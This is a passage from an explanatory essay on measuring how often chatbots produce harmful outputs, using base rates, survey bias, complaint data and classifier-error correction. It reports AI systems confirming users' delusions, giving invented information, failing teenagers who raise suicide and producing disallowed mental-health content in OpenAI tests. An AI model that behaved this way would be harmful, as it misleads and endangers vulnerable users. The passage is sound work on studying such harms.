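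If summaries appeared on 13.7% of searches, as in the audit by Xu and colleagues, the result would be about 62 billion a year. If they appeared on every search, it would be 450 billion. The same error rate therefore gives results that differ by a factor of seven, depending on the total used. Even the lowest result is uncertain, because Xu and colleagues found summaries on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others, so the right share depends on what people type. All three results also assume that Google gets ordinary searches wrong as often as difficult quiz questions.

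### Rates for different groups of users

An overall rate is an average over groups that may face very different risks. Suppose group g holds N_g conversations, of which a share r_g goes wrong. The number of harmful conversations is the sum of N_g × r_g over all groups. Dividing by the total number of conversations, N, gives:

overall rate = sum over groups of (N_g / N) × r_g

In words, each group contributes its share of use times its own rate.

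For many harms, two groups are enough. The first consists of at-risk conversations, meaning those in which the harm in question could occur, such as conversations with a user in crisis. The second consists of everything else, where the rate is zero. If 0.05% of conversations are at risk and 2% of those go wrong, the overall rate is:

0.0005 × 0.02 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

In 100 million conversations, 50,000 would involve a user in crisis, and 1,000 of those would go wrong. A company could truthfully advertise a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, even though the rate in conversations with users in crisis would be 1 in 50.

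The overall rate doesn't determine the failure rate among at-risk conversations. An overall rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that 0.005% of conversations were at risk and 20% of those went wrong, or that 0.5% were at risk and 0.2% of those went wrong. In the first case, the system fails one in five of the people who most need it to work. In the second, it handles nearly all of them well, and the remaining failures may be much harder to fix.

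New users can also dilute the overall rate. If a company signs up enough programmers to double the number of conversations, and none of the new ones are at risk, the overall rate drops to 1 in 200,000, although the same 1,000 conversations still go wrong. The overall rate can even improve while the system gets worse. If the at-risk share falls from 0.05% to 0.02% and the failure rate within it doubles to 4%, the overall rate falls by 20%, from 1 to 0.8 in 100,000.

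An average can also make a sensitive area look worse than it is. Sports made up 51% of the searches that Xu and colleagues ran, and health only 0.5%. Overall, 11% of the claims in Google's summaries were unsupported, compared with about 5% in health, though the health figure is less certain because only 74 health searches produced a summary. Using the overall rate for health summaries would roughly double their share of unsupported claims.

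Santoro argues that healthcare regulators should require usage totals broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway. Calculating a group's rate of harm requires both its harms and its usage. Hospitals record some of these characteristics, but a chatbot company often has to infer whether a user is a child or in crisis, so even the size of the at-risk group is an estimate.

### How risk builds up for one user

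A rate per conversation can look negligible to someone who has a conversation once a month and still matter to someone who has several a day. If each conversation has a probability p of going wrong, and the conversations are independent, the chance that a user meets at least one harmful conversation in n is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk of a harmful output is 1 in 10,000 per conversation, a user's chance of getting at least one is about 0.5% after 50 conversations, 5% after 500 and 39% after 5,000. A person who has ten conversations a week reaches 500 in less than a year.

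Independence means that the result of one conversation has no bearing on the next, which is often unrealistic. A person brings the same illness or beliefs to every conversation. Some chatbots carry over information from earlier conversations, so a false belief they once encouraged may return. A faulty update can raise the risk in all conversations at once. A bad conversation can also lower later risk, as when a user gets an alarming answer and stops using chatbots.

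In an extreme case, 1% of users face a risk of 1 in 100 per conversation and everyone else faces none. The average risk is still 1 in 10,000. After 500 conversations each, the vulnerable users have had five harmful conversations on average, and more than 99% of them have had at least one. So about 1% of all users have had a harmful conversation, compared with 5% if the risk were spread evenly, but the total number of harmful conversations is the same.

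More generally, if everyone has n conversations and the average risk per conversation is p, the share of users who have at least one harmful conversation can't exceed n × p, which is 5% here. This holds whether or not the conversations are independent. When harm is concentrated, fewer people experience it, but each experiences more of it. For one person's risk, though, p is the average over that person's own conversations, which can be far above the company-wide average.

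The Google summaries seem to show this kind of clustering. If every summary had 13 claims, and each claim independently had an 11% chance of being unsupported, about 22% of summaries would contain no unsupported claims. Xu and colleagues found that 42% contained none. Part of the difference is because some summaries are much shorter than others, but some searches probably also produce several unsupported claims at once.

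### Teenagers with long sessions

People also differ in how much they use a chatbot, so an average can hide the heaviest users. In October 2026 OpenAI released its first figures on how teenagers use ChatGPT. According to The Indian Express, teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it, and fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours without stopping.

Suppose that on a given day teenagers average exactly 15 minutes on ChatGPT, and 2% of them spend three hours. Those 2% contribute 3.6 of the 15 minutes, or 24% of all the time teenagers spend on it, and the other 98% average less than 12 minutes. OpenAI gave only upper limits for these figures, so the real share could be higher or lower. But if a harm develops over hours of conversation, as encouragement of a delusion may, most of it could occur in a group that barely affects the average.

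The number of teenagers in this group depends on how many use ChatGPT. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) reports that nearly 1.2 million of them used one of ChatGPT's learning tools in a single week, so there are at least that many. Two per cent of 1.2 million is 24,000, but if 10 million teenagers used ChatGPT, 2% would be 200,000. The number also depends on the period measured, because more teenagers will have had a three-hour session at some point in a month than on any one day. Even if the percentage is small, the number may be large enough to act on.

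Two other figures in the release are weaker evidence than they may appear. Over 80% of teenagers with sessions longer than three hours had made at least one request related to learning, but a single homework question meets that criterion, whatever the rest of the session was about. In nearly half of the conversations where ChatGPT displayed a reminder to take a break, the user paused or stopped within five minutes, but many conversations would have ended that soon anyway. To measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI would have to withhold it from a random selection of equally long conversations and compare how many ended in each group.

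Time spent also doesn't show how well ChatGPT responds to a teenager in crisis. On the day OpenAI released its figures, Common Sense Media, a non-profit focused on children and technology, published a test of this using more than a dozen accounts it had set up. In conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, ChatGPT often alerted the parents late or not at all, and it didn't reliably suggest a crisis line or professional help. OpenAI responded that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and that most of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked long enough, and that none of them produced a timely alert.

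A dozen accounts are too few for a precise failure rate, and a late alert is a different failure from a harmful reply. But the test covered the at-risk group, while OpenAI's figures were either averages over all teenagers or measures of how long they used ChatGPT. The test results and OpenAI's figures could both be accurate if ChatGPT serves most teenagers well for 15 minutes a day and often fails the few who talk to it about suicide.

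## How self-selected reports differ from survey samples

Even with the right usage total, an analyst who relies on user feedback counts harms only among the people who chose to give it. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's million users get a harmful output, and 5% of them leave feedback, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. The company then hears from 50 harmed users and 999 others. Harmed users make up about 4.8% of the feedback, about 48 times their share of all users.

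Feedback like this is a self-selected sample, which means data from people who decided for themselves whether to take part. The distortion comes from the ratio between the two response rates:

odds of harm in the feedback = odds of harm among all users × (response rate of harmed users ÷ response rate of other users)

The odds of harm are the number of harmed people divided by the number of unharmed people. In the example, harmed users respond 50 times as often as others, so the odds rise from 1/999 among all users to 50/999 in the feedback.

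The company can see the odds in the feedback but not the ratio of response rates. The same 4.8% could therefore come from very different user populations:

| How often harmed users respond, compared with others | Share of all users harmed |
|---|---|
| 50 times as often | 0.1% |
| 5 times as often | 1% |
| Equally often | 4.8% |
| Half as often | 9.1% |

The last row is realistic for harmful answers that users like.

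A low response rate isn't a problem in itself. Suppose 0.1% of users were harmed. If 1% of harmed users and 1% of the others responded, harmed users would make up 0.1% of the feedback on average. If 60% and 50% responded, they would make up 0.12%, which is close enough for most purposes. The feedback is biased when harm changes how willing people are to respond, as it nearly always does with complaints.

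### Why more responses don't remove the bias

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for how far a sample average is from the population average:

error = correlation × √((1 − f) / f) × standard deviation

For the chatbot, the error is the share of harmed users in the feedback minus their share among all users, and f is the fraction of users who respond. The correlation between responding and being harmed is calculated across all users, including those who don't respond. It is positive if harmed users respond more often than others and negative if less often. The middle term shrinks as more users respond and reaches zero when everyone does. The standard deviation measures how much users differ. For a harm that affects a share p of users, it is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is one half.

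To derive the formula, let R be 1 for users who responded and 0 for those who didn't, and let G be 1 for users who got a harmful output and 0 for those who didn't. The average of G among respondents is the average of R × G across all users, divided by f. Subtracting the average of G among all users leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance equals the correlation times both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the middle term.

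In the example, 1,049 of a million users respond, so the middle term is about 30.9. The standard deviation is 0.0316 and the correlation is 0.048. Multiplying the three gives an error of about 4.7 percentage points. Although the correlation is small, the error is large enough that an analyst who ignored the feedback and guessed a rate of zero would have been much closer to the true rate.

Collecting more feedback does not change the share that comes from harmed users if both response rates rise by the same factor. For example, if a more prominent button doubles the rates to 10% and 0.2%, harmed users still make up 4.8% of the feedback. The middle term falls from 30.9 to 21.8, but the correlation rises from 0.048 to 0.068, offsetting the decrease.

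Ten times as many users with the original response rates wouldn't change the 4.8% either, but the usual 95% margin of error would shrink from 1.3 points to 0.4. The company would become more confident in the same wrong figure. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

Random sampling avoids the paradox by keeping the correlation tiny. When chance alone decides who is sampled, the correlation is zero on average and typically about 1/√N in size, where N is the population size, which gives 0.001 for a million users. When people select themselves, nothing keeps it that small. If the correlation stays the same while the population grows 100-fold, the error grows 10-fold relative to that of a random sample of the same size.

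Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large survey from that year, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump, meaning that Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to say they supported him. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400. With a correlation of 0.05, close to the one in the chatbot example, even answers from half of all eligible voters would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

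The formula can't correct the feedback on its own, because calculating the correlation requires an independent figure for the whole population. The feedback comes only from people who responded, so it contains no information about how they differ from everyone else. The correlation also depends on the question. The same feedback could give a good estimate of what share of users write in Spanish, provided that Spanish speakers leave feedback about as often as other users.

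### A test with vaccination surveys

Researchers rarely have an independent figure to check a survey against, but in 2021 they had one for COVID-19 vaccination. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was compiling records of first doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared these records with three online surveys of American adults:

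| Survey | Responses | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 per survey | 4.2 points |

The largest vaccination survey was the least accurate. It put the vaccination rate at 70%, compared with 53% in the CDC's records, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). Bradley and colleagues calculated that the survey's 250,000 weekly responses in April were as informative as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The small Axios–Ipsos survey had much wider margins of error, but they included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

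Both large surveys, like the Ipsos panel, used some kind of random draw to choose whom to invite, rather than letting anyone join. Delphi–Facebook invited a random selection of active Facebook users. The Census Bureau drew households at random, but only from the roughly 81% for which it had a mobile number or email address. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a random sample of addresses, and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home. The three differed in whom they could reach and who then agreed to answer.

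A chatbot company that shows a pop-up survey to randomly chosen users has the same problem as the two large surveys. If 5% of harmed users and 0.1% of the others fill it in, the company gets the same 4.8% as in the first example, even though it invited users at random.

Survey organisations try to correct unbalanced samples by weighting, which means counting answers from under-represented groups more heavily. Delphi–Facebook weighted by age and gender but not by education, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. Household Pulse did weight by education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Weighting can only correct for characteristics the organisation knows about. A company could weight its feedback by country and age, but it can't weight by whether a user has been harmed, because that is what it is trying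 to find out.

Bradley and colleagues also found that a biased survey can mislead about changes. The two large surveys' errors were only a few percentage points in January but grew through the spring, so the surveys exaggerated the rise in vaccination as well as the level. The Delphi–Facebook team had said that its survey was for comparing places, groups and periods, and had advised caution about its estimates of the level. But the survey's ranking of the states agreed only weakly with the CDC's in March, and much better by May.

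A published reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), objects that the correlation in Meng's formula doesn't account for survey errors other than sampling bias, and that it can't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The first point is partly right. Meng assumes that people answer truthfully, but Bradley and colleagues calculated the correlation from the total error, so if some people falsely claimed to be vaccinated, their answers raised it too. The estimate was still off by 17 points, and a high correlation shows that it was wrong but not why.

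The pattern was similar in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys, one with a median of 25,000 responses and one with 2,700. The larger survey was off by 37% on average and the smaller one by 14%.

A small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys in Germany with official vaccination rates for adults under 60. In 29 of them, the error was too large to be explained by chance, and the median error was 9.8 percentage points.

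An error of four points matters little when the true figure is 53%, but it would ruin an estimate of a rare harm. Meng's formula gives a rough estimate of the error if a survey as good as Axios–Ipsos measured a harm that affects 0.1% of people. The standard deviation is about 16 times smaller for that harm than for vaccination, so if the formula's other two terms stayed the same, the error would shrink from 4.2 points to about 0.27. The survey would then show nearly 0.4%, almost four times the true rate.

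### What complaints on Reddit can show

Studies of AI harms often use discussion forums because they are public and contain far more detail than a thumbs-down rating. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied what Reddit users wrote about seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They searched 51 forums, some about AI and some general, such as r/AskReddit, covering November 2022 to June 2025.

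Their program collected 28,058 top-ranking posts and the 348,231 comments below them. They kept the posts that named one of the chatbots, removed duplicates, and dropped comments of ten words or fewer. That left 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments.

A language model then picked out the problems that people described and sorted them into seven categories from a US government framework for AI risk. On 200 entries that the researchers had also coded by hand, it chose the same category 87% of the time. The results were:

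| Category | Share of reported problems |
|---|---|
| Validity and reliability, such as invented facts | 58.39% |
| Accountability and transparency | 16.35% |
| Security and resilience | 9.27% |
| Safety | 6.39% |
| Fairness | 4.52% |
| Privacy | 3.85% |
| Explainability | 1.23% |

These shares add up to 100% because each is a share of the problems that people described. They don't mean that 6.39% of conversations were unsafe or that 6.39% of users encountered a safety problem. Li and colleagues had no count of the conversations that went well, or of the bad ones that nobody posted about.

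A category's share of complaints can also change when the harm it describes hasn't. If the chatbots became more accurate and half of the reliability complaints disappeared, the share about safety would rise from 6.4% to 9.0% with no additional safety problems. Reporting that "safety complaints are up 40%" would be misleading, because the 40% is the increase in their share, not their number.

Several stages of selection also determine which conversations are counted in the percentages. Someone has to use Reddit and think the experience worth a post. Other users then have to vote the post up, because Reddit's interface for researchers returned only the top posts for each search. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour popular posts, and that Reddit under-represents older people and those who don't speak English. The rule about short comments is a sensible way to remove "lol" and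 "thanks", but it also removes "same thing happened to me", which is some of the only evidence on a forum that a problem is common.

Some of the reported problems aren't harmful outputs in any ordinary sense. One user complained that the Gemini app was hard to open on their phone, and this was counted under accountability and transparency. Another described Mistral's willingness to write gore and sexual scenes, apparently as praise, and this was counted under safety.

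Self-selected reports can still show what a failure looks like. One user wrote that ChatGPT had suggested fixing a bug by switching off a browser security protection across an entire website, without mentioning the danger. An engineer can test for that behaviour straight away, no matter how many other people have seen it.

Research papers often call such shares "prevalence", a word that in medicine means the proportion of a population with a condition. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), a study of conversations with companion chatbots such as Replika, reports a prevalence of 18.7% for false or misleading information, meaning 18.7% of the 10,314 harmful instances that the researchers identified. Quoting this figure as the share of Replika's messages that contain misinformation changes the denominator from harmful instances to all messages, which is probably a much larger number.

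The shares also depend on who does the reporting. Of the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues kept from the Human Line Project, 95 came from the users themselves and 90 from someone else. The two groups described rather different problems:

| Feature | Users' own accounts | Accounts by others |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions of any kind | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Grandiose beliefs | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
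| Belief that the AI is conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Compulsive use of the chatbot | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Depression | 10.5% | 2.2% |

People with delusions often don't recognise that their beliefs are mistaken, so it makes sense that others usually report them. Depression and compulsive use are easier to notice in oneself. The overall figure of 55.1% for delusions therefore depends partly on the near-even split between accounts from users and accounts from other people. If three quarters of the accounts had come from other people, the figure would have been about 59%, and if three quarters had come from users, about 52%.

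### Asking people who never complained

For a probability sample, researchers select people at random, with each person having a known chance of selection. They can therefore reach people who would never press a report button or write to a regulator. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that roughly one in four American adults use chatbots daily, based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 members of a standing panel. Pew recruits the panel by drawing home addresses at random, according to The Next Web (2026).

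Many surveys ask how people use chatbots or what they think of them, but few ask whether a chatbot has harmed them. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) came closest when it surveyed 500 American users of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in January 2025. It found that 23% said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on information from a model, and 21% said they had felt manipulated by one. The margin of error was 5.1 points, so the first figure could be between about 18% and 28%.

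The center describes its sample as nationally representative. Survey companies use this phrase both for random samples and for samples of volunteers weighted to match the population, and volunteer samples can have the same problem as the large vaccination surveys. Still, only an enormous bias could produce 23% if such mistakes were as rare as the FTC complaints about ChatGPT.

The 23% is a share of people, and it isn't tied to a period or a number of conversations. If every respondent had had 100 independent conversations with the same risk, 23% would correspond to about 1 harmful conversation in 380. With 1,000 conversations each, it would be about 1 in 3,800. The survey also relies on users to judge what caused the mistake. Some may have misread a correct answer, and others may have made a bad decision and never discovered it.

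Other surveys measure harm less directly than their headlines suggest. For example, the USC Neely Center describes its AI index as covering people's positive and negative experiences. *Tracking Chat-Based AI Tool Adoption, Uses, and Experiences*, in the newsletter psychoftech, reports the index's results from October 2023, when 18% of 9,936 American adults had used a chatbot. When asked, "How harmful do you find AI applications such as ChatGPT, Bard, or Bing Chat?", about 11% of users answered "very" or "extremely".

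The one-in-nine figure may partly reflect speculation about harm rather than very harmful experiences. The researchers also asked people to explain in a sentence or two why their experience "could or could not be harmful", and the word "could" invites speculation. The most common concerns were that companies would replace workers, that students would cheat, and that people would spread false information without checking it. Users can reasonably have these worries without ever having received a harmful output.

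Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them* (2026) explicitly reports opinions. In June 2026, 29% of 3,488 adults thought that chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for stress, 22% thought the opposite, and about three in ten weren't sure. Many respondents presumably had never used chatbots this way and answered from news coverage or general attitudes to AI. The result shows how the public feels, but it isn't evidence of how often chatbots make stress worse.

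A better question would name a specific event and a period, such as "In the past three months, has a chatbot given you medical advice that you later learned was wrong?" Researchers would then ask those who say yes what happened and whether they reported it to anyone. The answers about reporting would help estimate how likely users are to report harms they recognise, much as Anderson's surveys did for fraud.

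Researchers also have to keep a question's wording the same to track a trend. Before 2026, Pew asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. It has since changed the question, so some of the reported growth in chatbot use between its 2024 and 2026 surveys could come from the new wording.

### Where surveys fail

Surveys work best for harms that are fairly common and people can recognise. For rare harms, even a large survey contains few relevant people. The Next Web reports that 4% of Pew's respondents use chatbots for companionship, which would be about 200 people. If none of them had experienced a particular harm, the rate among such users could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the rule of three.

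Careless answers are a bigger problem, because a larger sample doesn't reduce their share. If a harm has affected 0.1% of users and 0.5% of respondents tick "yes" by mistake, a survey of 5,000 users would get about 5 genuine answers and 25 mistaken ones. A survey of 50,000 would get about 50 and 250, so its estimate would be just as wrong but look more precise. The same error rate would hardly affect a figure like 23%.

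Researchers can estimate the rate of false yes answers by asking something almost nobody could truthfully say yes to, such as whether they have used a chatbot that doesn't exist. If 0.5% say yes, a result of 0.6% for a rare harm is not very reliable. Asking respondents to describe the harm also helps, because someone who ticked the wrong box will usually have nothing to describe.

Memory causes errors in both directions. People forget minor problems within weeks, but they often remember a dramatic event as more recent than it was. A user who had an alarming conversation in spring may include it when an autumn survey asks about the past three months. Asking about a shorter period reduces forgetting but leaves fewer events to count.

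Surveys also miss many of the people who are too badly harmed to report the harm themselves. Pew's surveys cover adults, so they don't include teenagers' own experiences. A user who still believes what a chatbot told them will answer that it has never misled them. Relatives' reports can reveal some of these cases but not how many others there are.

Estimates from different sources can therefore disagree widely even if no one has lied. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot's users average eight conversations a week. In a survey, 2% of users say they had a harmful conversation in the past week. The company's reviewers read a random sample and judge 1 conversation in 10,000 to be harmful. Users report 1 conversation in a million.

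At the reviewers' rate, no more than 0.08% of users would have had a harmful conversation that week, 25 times fewer than in the survey. Survey respondents may count things that the reviewers' criteria leave out, remember an older conversation or tick the wrong box. The reviewers may miss harms that are obvious only to someone who knows the user's situation. The apparent reporting probability is 1 in 100 based on the reviewers' figure and at most 1 in 2,500 based on the survey's.

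An average of the two rates would mean very little. The company would learn more by asking some survey respondents for permission to read the conversations they had in mind. If most were merely annoying, the reviewers' figure would look more credible. If reviewers agreed that many were harmful once they knew the context, the company would need to change how it reviews conversations.

### Which source can answer which question

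| Question | User reports and forum posts | Survey of randomly chosen users |
|---|---|---|
| What kinds of failure occur? | Yes, including rare and unexpected ones | Mostly those that the researchers thought to ask about |
| What do people who complain complain about? | Yes, for that channel | Only if enough respondents have complained |
| What share of users have had a common, recognisable bad experience? | No | Yes, if response is good and the question describes a specific event |
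| How many users has a rare, severe harm affected? | A lower bound at most, after checks for false and duplicate reports | Usually not, because careless answers can outnumber real cases |
| What share of harmed users report it? | No | Yes, for harms they recognise, if the survey asks about both |
| Has a chatbot harmed people who don't realise it? | Sometimes, through relatives or doctors | Rarely |
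| What share of conversations go wrong? | No | Only roughly, because people don't count their conversations |

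## Estimating the rate from sampled conversations

A company that stores conversations can estimate its harmful-output rate without waiting for complaints. It draws conversations at random from its logs and counts how many contain a harmful output. A conversation in which the user never noticed a problem is then as likely to enter the sample as one that led to a complaint. The method has five steps:

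1. Write down what counts as a harmful output, and choose the unit.
2. Draw conversations at random from all the traffic that the rate should describe.
3. Label them with an automated classifier, and have people check some of the labels.
4. Correct the flagged rate for the classifier's errors.
5. Give an interval that reflects both chance in the draw and uncertainty about those errors.

A failure rate estimated from conversations that weren't sampled at random can be very different from the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a test of ChatGPT's default model on mental-health conversations. The August 2025 version produced disallowed content in 73% of them and the October version in 7%. Because OpenAI made the test deliberately difficult, neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary use.

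A random sample has to be large if the harm is rare, so the company needs a classifier. Most of the difficulty comes from the classifier's mistakes.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves unflagged, so the false-positive rate is one minus the specificity. The flagged rate combines correct and false flags:

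flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. It requires sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than one, meaning the classifier flags a larger share of harmful conversations than of harmless ones.

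The classifier in the first section's example caught 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest, so its specificity was 99.5%. In a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, it flagged about 5,090, or 0.509%. The formula gives:

(0.00509 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.00009 / 0.895 ≈ 0.0001

This is 1 in 10,000, the true rate. But an analyst rarely knows the specificity so exactly, and the same flagged rate gives very different answers if the assumed specificity is slightly off:

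| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| 99.4% | −10 |
| 99.49% | −0.1 |
| 99.5% (correct) | 1 |
| 99.51% | 2.1 |
| 99.6% | 12 |
| 100% | 57 |

An error of one hundredth of a percentage point can double the estimate or push it below zero. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the estimate from 1 to about 1.1 in 10,000.

As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, the formula gives a negative rate whenever the flagged rate is lower than the assumed false-positive rate. No real rate can be negative, but an analyst who simply reports zero hides a useful warning that either the classifier makes fewer false flags than assumed or chance produced unusually few in this sample.

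In a footnote to its October 2025 figures on users in distress, OpenAI writes that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, which is another word for sensitivity. In the example above, recall is 90%, but precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are harmful, is under 2%. OpenAI didn't publish recall or precision for its own classifiers, or state whether it had corrected its figures for their errors. It estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that is the raw share of messages flagged, a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 could account for all of it.

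Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year to measure what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Its rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The paper also reports that most false positives were images that came close to breaking the rules. The same may be true of chatbot conversations, in which case an inflated rate would still reflect something undesirable, though not the harm the company set out to count.

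A classifier can also miss most harmful outputs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI model that judged conversations with agents handling customers' transactions, and found that it caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure. In one setting it flagged nothing. When a search of n conversations finds no harmful ones, the rule of three normally gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the harmful rate. If the classifier's sensitivity is only 20%, the limit rises to about 15/n, and if its sensitivity is unknown, the search gives no upper limit. A dashboard showing zero harmful conversations is therefore weak evidence that the rate is low until someone has tested whether the classifier can recognise harmful conversations.

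### How wide the interval should be

People estimate the specificity by labeling a set of conversations and counting how many of the harmless ones the classifier flagged. In the example, estimating it to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 1.9 million harmless conversations, which is more than the original sample. With 10,000 harmless conversations, the margin of error is about 0.14 percentage points, and the corrected rate could be from zero to about 16 in 10,000.

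The human labels alone would give a better estimate than this formula, which combines them with the classifier's million results. Ten thousand randomly drawn conversations contain about one harmful case on average, and finding exactly one is compatible with a rate of up to about 5.6 in 10,000.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the formula with a method called prediction-powered inference. It takes the flagged rate in the large sample and subtracts the average difference between the classifier's labels and the human ones in the small sample:

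estimate = flagged rate − average of (classifier label − human label)

They prove that this is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator when both samples are large. A tuned version also sets how much weight the classifier gets, from 0 (ignoring its results) to 1 (using them in full). In the example, their formula gives a weight of about 0.02. So better statistics mostly protect the estimate from a classifier that is too inaccurate for a harm this rare.

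The classifier is more useful for deciding what people should read. If reviewers check all 5,090 flagged conversations, they find the 90 harmful ones and discard the rest. They can then read 10,000 of the unflagged conversations to see what the classifier missed. If they find no harmful ones, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 300 missed cases. The estimate for the million conversations is therefore between 90 and about 390 harmful ones, or 0.9 to 3.9 per 10,000. Reviewers read about 15,000 conversations in total.

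These calculations treat the human labels as correct. The real uncertainty is larger for harms on which even clinicians often disagree, as they did when rating ChatGPT's responses.

A well-known example from medicine shows how much classifier error can widen an interval. In 2020, researchers tested people in Santa Clara County, California, for COVID-19 antibodies, and 1.5% of the tests were positive. If the test had been perfect, the 95% interval would have been 1.11% to 1.97%. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) gives an interval of 0.20% to 3.50% using one standard method that accounts for uncertainty about the test's errors.

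One practical way to include that uncertainty is to simulate it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (its sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (its specificity). The researchers then ran 10,000 simulations, each time redrawing whole papers, redrawing the sensitivity and specificity from the range that chance would produce, and applying the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval.

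They redrew whole papers because pairs from the same paper tend to resemble one another. An analyst of chatbot logs should redraw whole users for the same reason. The method also assumes that the classifier is equally accurate across the full data set, which is doubtful if, for example, it works well in English but poorly in other languages. And 94 dissimilar pairs are enough only when the thing being counted is common. With 3 errors among 94, the false-positive rate could be anything from about 1% to 9%, and false positives at that rate would outnumber the true cases of any rare harm.

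### A sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues drew 1,499,397 conversations at random from Claude's consumer traffic between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these on several scales from none to severe. Anthropic published the severe rates for three kinds of distortion in a summary, and the paper gives the rate for vulnerable users:

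| What the model rated | What "severe" means | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs | Claude confirms delusions or gives invented information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential for distorted value judgments | The user systematically relies on Claude for moral judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential for distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
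| User vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis or otherwise extremely vulnerable | 1 in 300 |

Mild forms of each distortion were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations, and included cases as minor as failing to correct a wrong statistic. Someone could quote the mild rate to alarm readers or the severe rate to reassure them. The vulnerability figure describes the users, not Claude's responses.

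With a sample this large, chance affects the results very little. The rate for severe belief distortion, 0.076%, has a margin of error below 0.005 percentage points. The published intervals include only this sampling error, and the classifier's errors could be far larger. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 remaining conversations as severe, that would add about 1,100 cases, nearly as many as it found.

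Sharma and colleagues checked the classifier, but their check can't rule this out. A person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. Opus chose the same level in 74% of them and came within one level in 96%, but an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. The researchers also drew the 50 conversations from those that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and deliberately over-represented apparently severe cases, so the check can't show how often Opus mislabels ordinary traffic.

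The filter can also remove conversations it should keep. In a separate test on 5,000 user-rated conversations, it removed about 12% of those that Opus rated as moderate or severe on at least one scale. If the filter performed similarly on ordinary traffic, the true rates would be only slightly higher than the published ones. The filter was also designed to remove conversations in which the user had malicious aims, so the published rates exclude any harm in those.

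The classifier made one clear error when Sharma and colleagues looked at users who treated Claude as an authority over them. In many of the flagged conversations, users had instead demanded that Claude call them "Master", the reverse of what the classifier was supposed to find. This was the second most common kind of relationship in that group. The researchers warn against reading their rates as precise estimates, which seems right. The data support the claim that severe cases were uncommon but present, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 3,000.

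### Why "potential" isn't confirmed harm

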